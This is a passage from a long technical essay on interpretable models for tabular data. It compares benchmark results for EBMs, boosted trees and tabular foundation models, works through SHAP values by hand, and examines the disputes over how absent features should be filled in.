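Experiments can test whether accurate interpretable models exist in practice. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared six methods on 40 yes-or-no prediction problems, tuning each on data kept separate from the final test. It used AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (a defaulter, say) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

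| Model | Mean AUC, all 40 datasets | Mean AUC, 24 real datasets | Mean size on the real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 133 rules and linear terms |

The EBM led overall, but 16 of the datasets were synthetic ones that Krishnamoorthy designed to test how methods handle combinations of features. On the real datasets, LightGBM was ahead by 0.0014, which is a tie for most purposes and supports Rudin's criticism of the DARPA chart. The two remaining methods were Krishnamoorthy's own. They had 134 and 140 components on the real data and about the same AUC as RuleFit. Shrinking a model from thousands of components to about 130 therefore lowered AUC by roughly 0.01.

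*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested more datasets but no black boxes, so its results show which interpretable models do best but not whether they match black boxes. It ran nine methods on 137 real datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. On numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first and plain linear models were near the bottom, so choosing a simpler model can still reduce accuracy. But symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did not differ significantly from EBMs in a direct comparison.

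EBMs performed slightly better than the other methods on yes-or-no outcomes. One method did badly throughout, and the results of the rest overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the classes overlapped, but mostly failed. Someone building a credit model therefore has to try several methods, which can be slow. One algorithm that searches for optimal small trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree-building, although its trees were smaller and about as accurate.

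### Whether people can read the winning models

An EBM with 2,278 table cells can be easier to read than a black box with 1,674 leaves. As Krishnamoorthy acknowledges, the cell count overstates the difficulty because cells and leaves aren't equivalent units. A hundred cells along a debt curve make one graph that a loan officer can read at a glance. The leaves of a boosted model are scattered over many trees, and the effect of debt may depend on almost any other feature.

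How much a person has to read also depends on what they want to check. Suppose an EBM has 20 features and 10 pairwise terms. Checking one applicant's score means adding 30 numbers. Checking the whole model means studying 20 graphs and 10 tables. A regulator could do that in an afternoon, but a defendant probably couldn't do it at all. RuleFit has 133 terms, and Krishnamoorthy estimates that its rules typically combine three or four conditions each, so someone checking the whole model may have to read several hundred conditions.

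Rudin's own standard is stricter. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. The CORELS list and the scoring system meet this standard, but an EBM with dozens of graphs doesn't. Much of the evidence that interpretable models match boosted trees therefore comes from models that people can inspect piece by piece but can't keep in mind all at once. The Broward County rule list is short enough to keep in mind and matches boosted trees, but no model predicts well on that problem.

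### Tabular foundation models

*Tabular foundation models* have replaced boosted trees as the strongest black boxes for tables. Each is a large neural network trained once on a huge collection of datasets, often synthetic. A lender gives the network its past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. The best known is TabPFN, from Prior Labs.

These models improved quickly on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. It rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system based on wins and losses against rivals. In the benchmark's founding paper, *TabArena* (2025), a tuned conventional neural network led with 1569, LightGBM had 1532 and an early TabPFN had 1414. By September 2026, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), TabPFN-3.5 had 1866 and the best version of LightGBM had 1404. On the usual Elo scale, a 462-point gap means winning about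 93% of comparisons.

*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists EBMs among the methods on TabArena, but Prior Labs' tables leave them out. Jia and colleagues directly compared six models on small datasets with numerical outcomes, ranking them on each dataset by average error, where 1 is best. The mean rank was 1.63 for an older version of the foundation model TabPFN, 2.26 for an EBM and 3.30 for XGBoost's boosted trees.

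This is a serious problem for the claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy on tabular data. In her 2025 essay, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". The TabArena results make that hard to defend as a general claim, but they don't test it directly because the benchmark doesn't separate noisy problems from others.

Ranks and win rates also don't show how large the difference is, since a model can win nearly every comparison by a small margin. Prior Labs reports that switching from LightGBM to the best model for each dataset would cut error by 16.4% on average. For a model with an AUC of 0.91, cutting the distance from a perfect score by that much would raise the AUC to about 0.925. A hospital screening thousands of patients might care about this difference, while a small lender might reasonably prefer a model it can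 check.

The advantage also shrinks on data that resemble many real decisions. On a harder benchmark, tuned conventional networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 when the test cases came from later dates than the training data, from new groups such as a new hospital, or from very large tables. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the networks on later dates and new groups when tables with more than 100,000 rows were excluded. A lender's cases always come from later dates, because it uses past loans to predict next year's defaults. But the conventional networks are black boxes too, so this finding doesn't show that an EBM would do as well.

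Some researchers try to make foundation models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaced the last stage of such models with a weighted average of past outcomes, so a lender could see which earlier borrowers counted towards a prediction and by how much. On 55 datasets this version was 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of TabICL, a similar model without the change. Like a prototype network, it shows which examples the model treated as similar but not why. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some readable structure inside TabPFN but says that very little is understood about how these models compute their predictions. Foundation models can also be good at identifying which features matter in a population, but *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this doesn't make the model itself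 transparent.

A foundation model can also help people build an interpretable one. EBMs usually choose their pairwise terms by looking at the error left after fitting the single-feature curves, which can miss features that matter only in combination. Jia and colleagues used TabPFN to find combinations of up to three features and used the most frequent ones as terms in an EBM, which then predicted better than with terms chosen the usual way. The EBM that came second in their ranking had four of these terms. Rudin likewise accepts black boxes as a way to find out what accuracy is possible. A bank could run TabPFN on its own records and, if its EBM is much less accurate, look for a missing feature or combination before giving up on an interpretable model.

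### Language and hybrid models

Language is an even harder case for Rudin's position than images, which at least have prototype networks. Her three main examples of interpretable models are rule lists, scoring systems and prototype networks, and none of them comes close to replacing a modern language model. The effect of a word depends on the words around it ("good" means something else after "not"), often over long distances, so a model with a curve for each word and a few pairwise terms can't represent a paragraph. For summarizing medical notes or answering legal questions, the realistic choice is usually between a black box and no model.

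If a black box is more accurate for only some cases, a *hybrid model* can use it for those and simple rules for the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues show one for predicting rearrest. One rule predicts no arrest for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, and two more rules cover other groups. Everyone else goes to a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. The builder can choose how many cases the rules should cover and see how that affects accuracy.

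In a hybrid model, the people whom the rules cover may differ systematically from those sent to the black box. Across three datasets and four ways of building hybrids, Jabbar Zare and colleagues found that some demographic groups could get mostly interpretable decisions while others went mostly to the black box. Limiting this gap during training reduced it considerably, with little loss of accuracy. People still sent to the black box would need a post-hoc explanation.

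## Calculating SHAP values by hand

SHAP's calculation comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide a payoff that several people earn together when each person's contribution depends on who else takes part. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Someone who knows the profit for every possible group of employees can calculate how much one employee adds to each group and average those amounts.

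Each group is a *coalition*, and the *value function* v gives its payoff. SHAP replaces employees with features and profit with a prediction. A coalition S is then a set of features whose values are treated as known, and v(S) is the output we assign to the model when it has only those features. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so we have to choose a rule for absent features. The choice can change every SHAP value, but the arithmetic is the same under any rule, so we take v as given for now.

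### The formula

If a model has n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over every coalition S without i of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the *marginal contribution* of feature i to coalition S, meaning the change in output when i is added to the features already known. The first bracket is a weight, where |S| is the number of features in S and ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1).

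The weights make sense if we imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! have the members of S first, then i, then the remaining features. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. This means we can get the same number more easily by hand if we list every order, write down how much the output changes when feature i appears in each, and average the changes.

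### Two symptoms and one score

Lundberg and Lee use a made-up sickness score that depends on two symptoms. It is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, there are two orders to consider:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough, fever | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 2 |

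Whichever symptom is added first raises the score from 0 to 5, and the other then lowers it from 5 to 2. Each symptom's SHAP value is therefore +1, the average of +5 and −3, although neither symptom changes the score by +1 in either order.

### Three men and one prize

In their other example, three men take a quiz and together win a dollar for each question the top scorer answers correctly. The first man gets 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so they win $5. The value of a coalition is the highest score among its members.

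| Order | First man adds | Second man adds | Third man adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First, third, second | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, first, third | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Second, third, first | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Third, first, second | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, second, first | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The formula gives the first man the same $3, using four coalitions instead of six orders. He adds $5 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), $1 to the second man alone (1/6), $5 to the third man alone (1/6) and $1 to the other two together (1/3). The weighted sum is 5/3 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1/3 = 3.

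With three features, either calculation takes a few minutes. Twenty features have more than a million coalitions, so software usually has to estimate the values or exploit the model's structure.

### Additive explanations and their properties

Lundberg and Lee arrived at Shapley's formula by asking what a good explanation should look like. They considered explanations of this form:

explanation = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

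Each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent, and each φ (phi) is the credit for one feature. The constant φ₀ is the output with no features known. They called methods that produce such explanations *additive feature attribution methods* and identified six, including LIME. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through a neural network, and the remaining three already used Shapley's equations.

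For the patient with both symptoms, the explanation gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the model's score. Without the cough, it would give 1, but the model's score is 5. An additive explanation can therefore match the prediction it was made for and still be badly wrong about similar cases.

Lundberg and Lee wanted such explanations to have three properties. *Local accuracy*, also called completeness or efficiency, requires φ₀ and the credits to add up to the model's prediction. *Missingness* requires a feature that is absent from the case being explained to get no credit. This property has no effect when every feature is present, as in both games.

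*Consistency* means that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its credit in the second must not be smaller. Suppose the sickness score is revised so that fever alone gives 6 and both symptoms give 3, while cough alone still gives 5. Fever now adds 6 when it comes first, up from 5, and −2 when it comes second, up from −3. A consistent method can't give fever less credit after this change, and fever's SHAP value rises from 1 to 2. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

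Their uniqueness theorem states that, once we fix the value function, the only additive explanation with all three properties is the one that assigns each feature its Shapley value. This theorem is the main reason they gave for preferring SHAP to the other methods.

### A missing condition

As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose we use only one order and always reveal fever before cough. Fever gets +5 and cough gets −3, which add up to the correct score of 2. This rule is also consistent, because each credit is a single marginal contribution and can't fall unless that contribution falls. The rule therefore has all three properties but gives different credits from SHAP.

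The rule fails a fourth condition, *symmetry*, which requires equal credit for two features that add the same amount to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee adapted a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young that included symmetry, but they thought the other properties made it unnecessary. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample with three features, in which a method with all the stated properties gives one feature all the credit and SHAP gives each feature a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives another with two features and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry.

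Adding symmetry fixes the mathematics, but it isn't always a harmless assumption. In his comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher proves that any weighted average over the orders satisfies the original three properties, and argues that unequal weights can be useful. In one example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate starts at 10% and reaches 98% once the analyst knows that the worker has a fever, a positive swab and no dry cough. Learning about the fever first raises the estimate by 10 points, but learning about it straight after the swab raises it by only 3, because the estimate is already 96%.

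Fever gets about 7 points when we average over all six orders. But people usually check for fever and cough before taking a swab, and fever gets 10 points if we average only the two orders that end with the swab. Weighting all six orders equally therefore understates how much the analyst usually learns from the fever check. Equal weights are easier to defend for a loan application, where the lender receives all the features at once.

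The theorem as printed in 2017 also has an error in its weights, which its authors have since corrected. It sums over coalitions that include feature i but uses the weights for coalitions that don't. Applying it to the sickness score would require the factorial of −1, which is undefined.

### The linear case

For a linear model nobody has to list orders at all. Write the model as

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

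and suppose that the features are independent, so that one gives no clue to another. The expected output for a coalition then comes from putting in the actual values of the known features and the mean values of the rest. When feature i joins, the term wᵢ × (mean of xᵢ) changes to wᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

for every coalition, so the average over orders is the same number. A SHAP value in a linear model is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean.

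Take the loan formula, 10 + 2 × late payments + 0.5 × debt − 0.1 × income, and the applicant with three late payments, $20,000 of debt and an income of $60,000. Suppose the average applicant has one late payment, $10,000 of debt and an income of $50,000. The SHAP values are

- late payments: 2 × (3 − 1) = +4
- debt: 0.5 × (20 − 10) = +5
- income: −0.1 × (60 − 50) = −1

The SHAP values add up to 8 percentage points. The average prediction is 10 + 2 + 5 − 5 = 12%, and adding 8 gives the applicant's prediction of 20%.

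The preprint by Lundberg and Lee gives the correct credits for this case but prints the constant φ₀ as b. Here b is 10, and 10 + 8 is 18, which is 2 points short of the prediction. The missing 2 points are the weighted means, 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 50. In general, if we add up the credits we get

(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) − (w₁ × mean of x₁ + … + wₙ × mean of xₙ)

so completeness requires

φ₀ = b + w₁ × mean of x₁ + … + wₙ × mean of xₙ

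which is the average prediction. The conference version repeats the slip, although Lundberg and Lee define φ₀ there as the output with all inputs switched off. Printing b is harmless only when the weighted means cancel out, as they do if an analyst has shifted every feature to have a mean of zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even with symmetry added, the theorem is relevant only to people who already want an additive explanation with these properties. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether people should want one. Part of their criticism concerns a condition in Shapley's original proof. If we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each player's share of the combined game must equal the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

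This condition is a large part of why the answer is unique. For example, we can split the sickness score into a game worth 5 when fever is present, a game worth 5 when cough is present, and a game worth −8 only when both are present. Fever gets all of the first value, cough gets all of the second, and by symmetry they split the −8 equally, so each ends up with 5 − 4 = 1. Sarpong and Commey explain that any game breaks down into pieces like these, so the total can be divided in only one way.

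Kumar and colleagues accept that the condition is useful for linear models, but they quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than Shapley's other conditions. Without it, a method could give nothing to features that never matter and divide the total equally among the others. In the loan example, late payments, debt and income would each get 8/3, or about 2.7 points, even though the applicant's income lowers her risk.

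They complain that SHAP values can be just as uninformative for models that aren't additive. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with means of zero. If any feature is absent, the expected output is zero. Only the full coalition has any value, so every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its size. When the features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

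Equal shares are reasonable here for showing which features the result depended on, since the expected output falls to zero if either is missing. But they don't help someone decide which feature to change. Adding 0.1 to the smaller feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by 1%.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that dividing credit suits the way people explain things. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average one. For the loan applicant, they account for the 8 points between 12% and 20%. But if the lender refuses anyone above 19.5%, she probably wants to know what added the last half point. Completeness is more useful to an auditor checking that the explanation covers the whole score. Consistency is more useful to a data scientist comparing two versions of a model than to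 the applicant, who is scored by only one.

Another of their examples is a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, when a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues think that splitting the credit conflicts with this preference. But Shapley's rule at least ranks the causes as Lipton would. If we give long wings a value of 1, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

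Verdinelli and Wasserman raise a similar objection in *Feature Importance* (2023). They see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It is defined exactly as the average change over all orders, but that average may not equal the change in any single order. For example, the first man in the quiz gets $3 although he always adds either $5 or $1.

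The best defence of additivity may be modest. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that completeness matters most because it ties the credits to the prediction people want to explain. On this view, the other conditions do little to justify Shapley's rule in particular. They govern how to combine the coalitions' values, and no way of combining them can correct a badly chosen value function.

SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, accept that the value function is a separate choice. In a 2022 paper with Chen and others, they wrote that machine learning models are "not coalitional games by default" and that the uniqueness of SHAP depends on how someone defines the game. An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much the choice can matter. A model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If absent features count as 0, each feature gets a credit of 1/2. If an absent first feature counts as 1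 and an absent second feature as 0, the second feature gets all the credit. The prediction is 1 in both cases, and both sets of credits satisfy the theorem.

### Whether people divide credit the same way

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgment, assuming that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations of humans who understand it. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, they asked 30 people to divide the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, and 52 people to divide the $5 prize among the three men. They compared the most common answer in each group with the credits from SHAP and from rival methods, and reported much stronger agreement with SHAP.

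The sickness score is a weak test of Shapley's rule because any method that treats the two symptoms alike and divides the whole score gives +1 to each. A participant could get there by halving 2 without thinking about orders. The prize is a better test because an equal split would give each man about $1.67 and a winner-takes-all rule would give the first man $5. People can also reach $3, $2 and $0 by reasoning that either of the first two men could have won $4 alone, so they share that equally, and the first man keeps the extra dollar that only he could win.

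But the most common answer may not be a majority answer, and two small games can't show what people would think of a model with fifty interacting features. The prize story is also about earned money, which could make people think about fair pay in ways that may not apply to pixels or debts. Since the researchers asked everyone to divide the credit, the results don't show whether people would choose to explain a prediction that way. The participants also knew the rules of the game beforehand, whereas someone reading SHAP values for a black box is trying to work out the rules from how the credit is divided.

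## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

Most models need every input, so to find the value of a coalition, an analyst has to fill in the absent features with substitute values and then run the model. The rule for choosing these substitutes is part of the value function. Sarpong and Commey think this rule often matters more than any other choice in the calculation, and they want researchers to report it.

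### Four value functions

The simplest rule takes all the absent values from one reference input, the *baseline* b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Here x_S is the case's own values for the features in coalition S, and b_rest the baseline's values for the others. This needs only one run of the model per coalition, but the baseline can be arbitrary. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that lowers its prediction by 10 for men. With an all-zero baseline, a man's sex gets a credit of 0 if the data record men as 0, and −10 if they record men as 1, although the model and the man are the same. A baseline of average values avoids this, but it describes a person who is part male and part female. In images, a black baseline can't give credit to black pixels, because replacing black with black changes nothing.

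Choosing the baseline is sometimes useful. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a refused applicant a baseline that matches her on features she can't change, such as her age. Those features then get no credit, and the explanation covers only the ones she could change.

The *marginal* rule replaces the single baseline with background data, usually the training data or a sample of it:

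v(S) = average of f(x_S, r_rest) over all rows r of the background data

Each row serves as the baseline in turn, so a marginal SHAP value is the average of the baseline SHAP values for all the rows. (The name refers to the distribution of the absent features and has nothing to do with marginal contributions.)

Changing the background data changes the comparison behind a SHAP value. If the background data include all applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, the loan applicant's income of $60,000 lowers her predicted risk by 1 point. If they include only approved applicants, who earn $70,000 on average, the same income raises her predicted risk by 1 point. Both numbers are correct, but the second is probably more useful to someone who wants to know why she wasn't approved.

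The *conditional* rule uses only cases that share the known values:

v(S) = average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

The two rules differ when features are correlated. Suppose a patient's weight is known to be 120 kg and her body mass index (BMI) is absent. The marginal rule may fill in a BMI of 19 from another patient, which would make her 2.5 metres tall. The conditional rule uses only BMIs that people of her weight have.

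The *causal* rule asks what would happen if someone set the known features to their values in the real world:

v(S) = average of f(X) after setting X_S to x_S

Researchers write this as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Setting a feature changes whatever it causes but leaves its own causes alone. For example, a higher income might raise someone's savings, but it can't change her age. Under the conditional rule, learning her income also changes the estimate of her age, so income can get credit that belongs to age. Sun, Liu and colleagues call this causal reversal in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026).

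To apply the causal rule, analysts must know which features affect which others, and they rarely do. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses only a rough ordering, in which age and sex come first, then income and savings, then credit.

Many papers call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold". The *data manifold* is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie. There are other variants too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight formulations, none of which made analysts' decisions more accurate.

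### An example with two identical features

When features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules agree. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ when features are dependent. Its example has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. Both are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂, and the case to explain has both features at 1.

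Now alter the model so that it adds 10 to the output when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. That combination never occurs, so the altered model gives the same output as the original on every real case. These are the values of all four coalitions, followed by the SHAP values:

| | Original, marginal | Original, conditional | Altered, marginal | Altered, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
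| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 0.25 |

For the original model, the two rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal rule fills in x₁ with 0 half the time regardless of x₂, so the average output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional rule, x₁ must be 1 because x₂ is 1, so the average output is 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and the features share the credit equally.

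For the altered model, the marginal rule fills in x₂ with 0 half the time when only x₁ is known. The model returns 11 in those runs and 1 in the others, for an average of 6. If x₁ comes first, x₁ adds 5.5 and x₂ then subtracts 5. If x₂ comes first, x₂ adds nothing and x₁ then adds 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets −2.5. These still sum to 0.5, as completeness requires, so checking the total wouldn't reveal anything odd.

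The causal answer depends on why the features are equal. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, and the original model's SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. Both situations produce the same data, so no amount of data of this kind could show which answer is right.

### True to the model or true to the data

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. Conditional averages are hard to calculate, so they used marginal averages as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the approximation or the definition was the mistake.

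In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) thought the problem was SHAP's use of the marginal rule to approximate conditional averages, since features in real data are rarely independent. They developed better estimates of those averages. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal rule was correct and that estimating the conditional averages more accurately made SHAP worse.

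The argument for the marginal rule separates a feature in the world from the number entered into the model. A borrower's income may be tied to her age and savings, but a clerk can change the entry for income and leave the other entries alone. Only the entries cause the output. To find the effect of one entry, we should therefore change it while the others keep their usual distribution, as the marginal rule does. This causal argument is only about the model, so it doesn't require knowing how income and age affect each other in the world.

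Both groups ran tests on linear models with normally distributed features, and each found that the other's method gave wrong answers. Janzing and colleagues counted the marginal answer as correct, which for a linear model is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Aas and colleagues counted the conditional SHAP value as correct. They found that the marginal approximation did worse than their own methods once the correlation between features exceeded about 0.05. In one test with ten features, the marginal approximation's average error was 1.18, against 0.20 for their best method. Each group measured error against the quantity it preferred, so these experiments can't show which quantity is better.

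The example shows why better calculation can't settle the dispute. The model f = x₁ gives the same output as another model, f = x₂, on every real case. If an explanation should depend only on a model's output on real cases, both models must get the same explanation. But if features a model doesn't use should get no credit, the explanation must credit only x₁ for the first model and only x₂ for the second. No value function can meet both requirements. Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data".

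*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise, a version of the marginal rule that runs the model only on realistic inputs. This would stop the added 10 from affecting the explanation. But the only realistic input with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so in this example x₂ would still get credit from a model that ignores it.

### The case against each choice

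Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. A model is not trained on impossible inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless, and a marginal SHAP value mixes these outputs with meaningful ones.

They tested this with an outlier detector. Each of 10,000 simulated cases had 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value instead. The detector classified every case correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit. With the marginal rule, about a quarter of explanations failed to do this when there was little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The marginal rule had combined values from different cases, which created new outliers that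 the detector reacted to. The conditional rule made far fewer errors.

The test's right answer is based on how the data were made, but the detector might have relied on other features. The test still shows that marginal values can describe behaviour that would never occur in use.

Someone could also exploit this weakness on purpose. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal rule gave sex no importance in the second version, while the conditional rule gave similar explanations for both. An auditor who used the marginal rule might conclude that the second version had fixed a bias, even though nearly all its predictions were the same as before.

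But the conditional rule can make a model appear to use features it ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients, and all seven of the ten features that the model ignored still got credit. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a model that predicted deaths without using BMI. When they included BMI among the features to be explained, it got credit and the credit of the other features fell. So the explanation also depends on which unused features the analyst includes.

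In practice, there may be no other matching cases to average. Suppose nobody else in the lender's records shares any of the applicant's exact values, such as her income or debt. Once any one feature is known, she is the only match, so the first feature revealed gets the whole difference between her prediction and the average, and the later ones get nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature equal credit, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to cause this.

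Analysts can count similar cases as matches, but then they have to decide how similar the cases must be. They can also train a second model to estimate the missing values or the average output. Chen and colleagues consider this the most promising approach, but the second model is usually another neural network, so the explanation of one black box relies on another, and the true averages are rarely available to check its estimates against.

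*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) extends the argument of Janzing and colleagues and concludes that nobody should use the conditional rule when features are correlated. The leukaemia experiment, in which sharing credit between correlated genes helped, suggests that this conclusion is too strong. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) treats the two kinds of Shapley value as meeting different needs and focuses on estimating the conditional kind.

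### The Bank of England simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino describe a simulation that seems to show that correlation makes SHAP unreliable whatever the purpose. They created two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

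They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance to each. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking of the weights used to generate the data, and repeated everything 500 times.

They compared the rankings of the top ten features using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With independent features, all the methods scored close to 1. With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were negative. For scale, if the most important of ten features drops to last place and the other nine keep their order, the score is 0.45. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

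Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods do not reliably identify what drives a model's behaviour. But they compared the rankings with the process that generated the simulated data, and a model can differ from that process. Their scores therefore mix errors in fitting the model with errors in explaining it. Suppose income affects default and savings don't, but savings are correlated with income and a random forest makes most of its splits on savings. A faithful explanation of the forest would rank savings first, and they would count that as an error by SHAP.

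Linear regression is one way to separate them. Under the marginal rule, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the mean, however correlated the features are. Features that vary equally should therefore rank in the order of their fitted weights. With 50,000 rows, those weights should be close to the true ones. If the features and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in a weight is about 0.0045, or 0.014 if the other features explain 90% of that feature's variation.

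So if marginal SHAP ranked the features badly even for linear regression, correlation probably wouldn't be the reason. The noise might be very large, several true weights might be nearly equal, or some features might vary more than others. Cickovic and Serafino don't say which rule they used, and the conditional rule could also explain a bad ranking because it shares credit between correlated features by design. Comparing each ranking with the fitted model's weights would have shown how much of the error came from the explanation.

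The simulation does support the narrower warning that a SHAP ranking can be badly wrong as a list of what drives defaults in the world, even when the correlations are modest and the true relationship is a simple sum. These results are less of a concern for a bank that only wants to know how its model uses its inputs.

### Which choice suits which purpose

The marginal rule suits a refused applicant or an engineer looking for a fault, because both need to know how the model responds to its inputs. It gave the better ranking in the LendingClub test, where the aim was to lower an applicant's predicted risk, and it is much easier to calculate. To explain a particular comparison, such as why an applicant was refused and her neighbour approved, one can use the neighbour as a fixed baseline.

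The conditional rule suits someone who wants to know what information the predictions carry. In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar finances, although sex was not an input. The marginal rule would assign sex an attribution of zero, while the conditional rule could show a link between sex and credit limits through other features. Such a link would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove discrimination. Comparing the limits of similar men and women directly would be simpler.

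Scientists have a similar reason to use the conditional rule, and Frye and colleagues tested whether it measures how informative a feature is. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those drugs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP values of the original forest.

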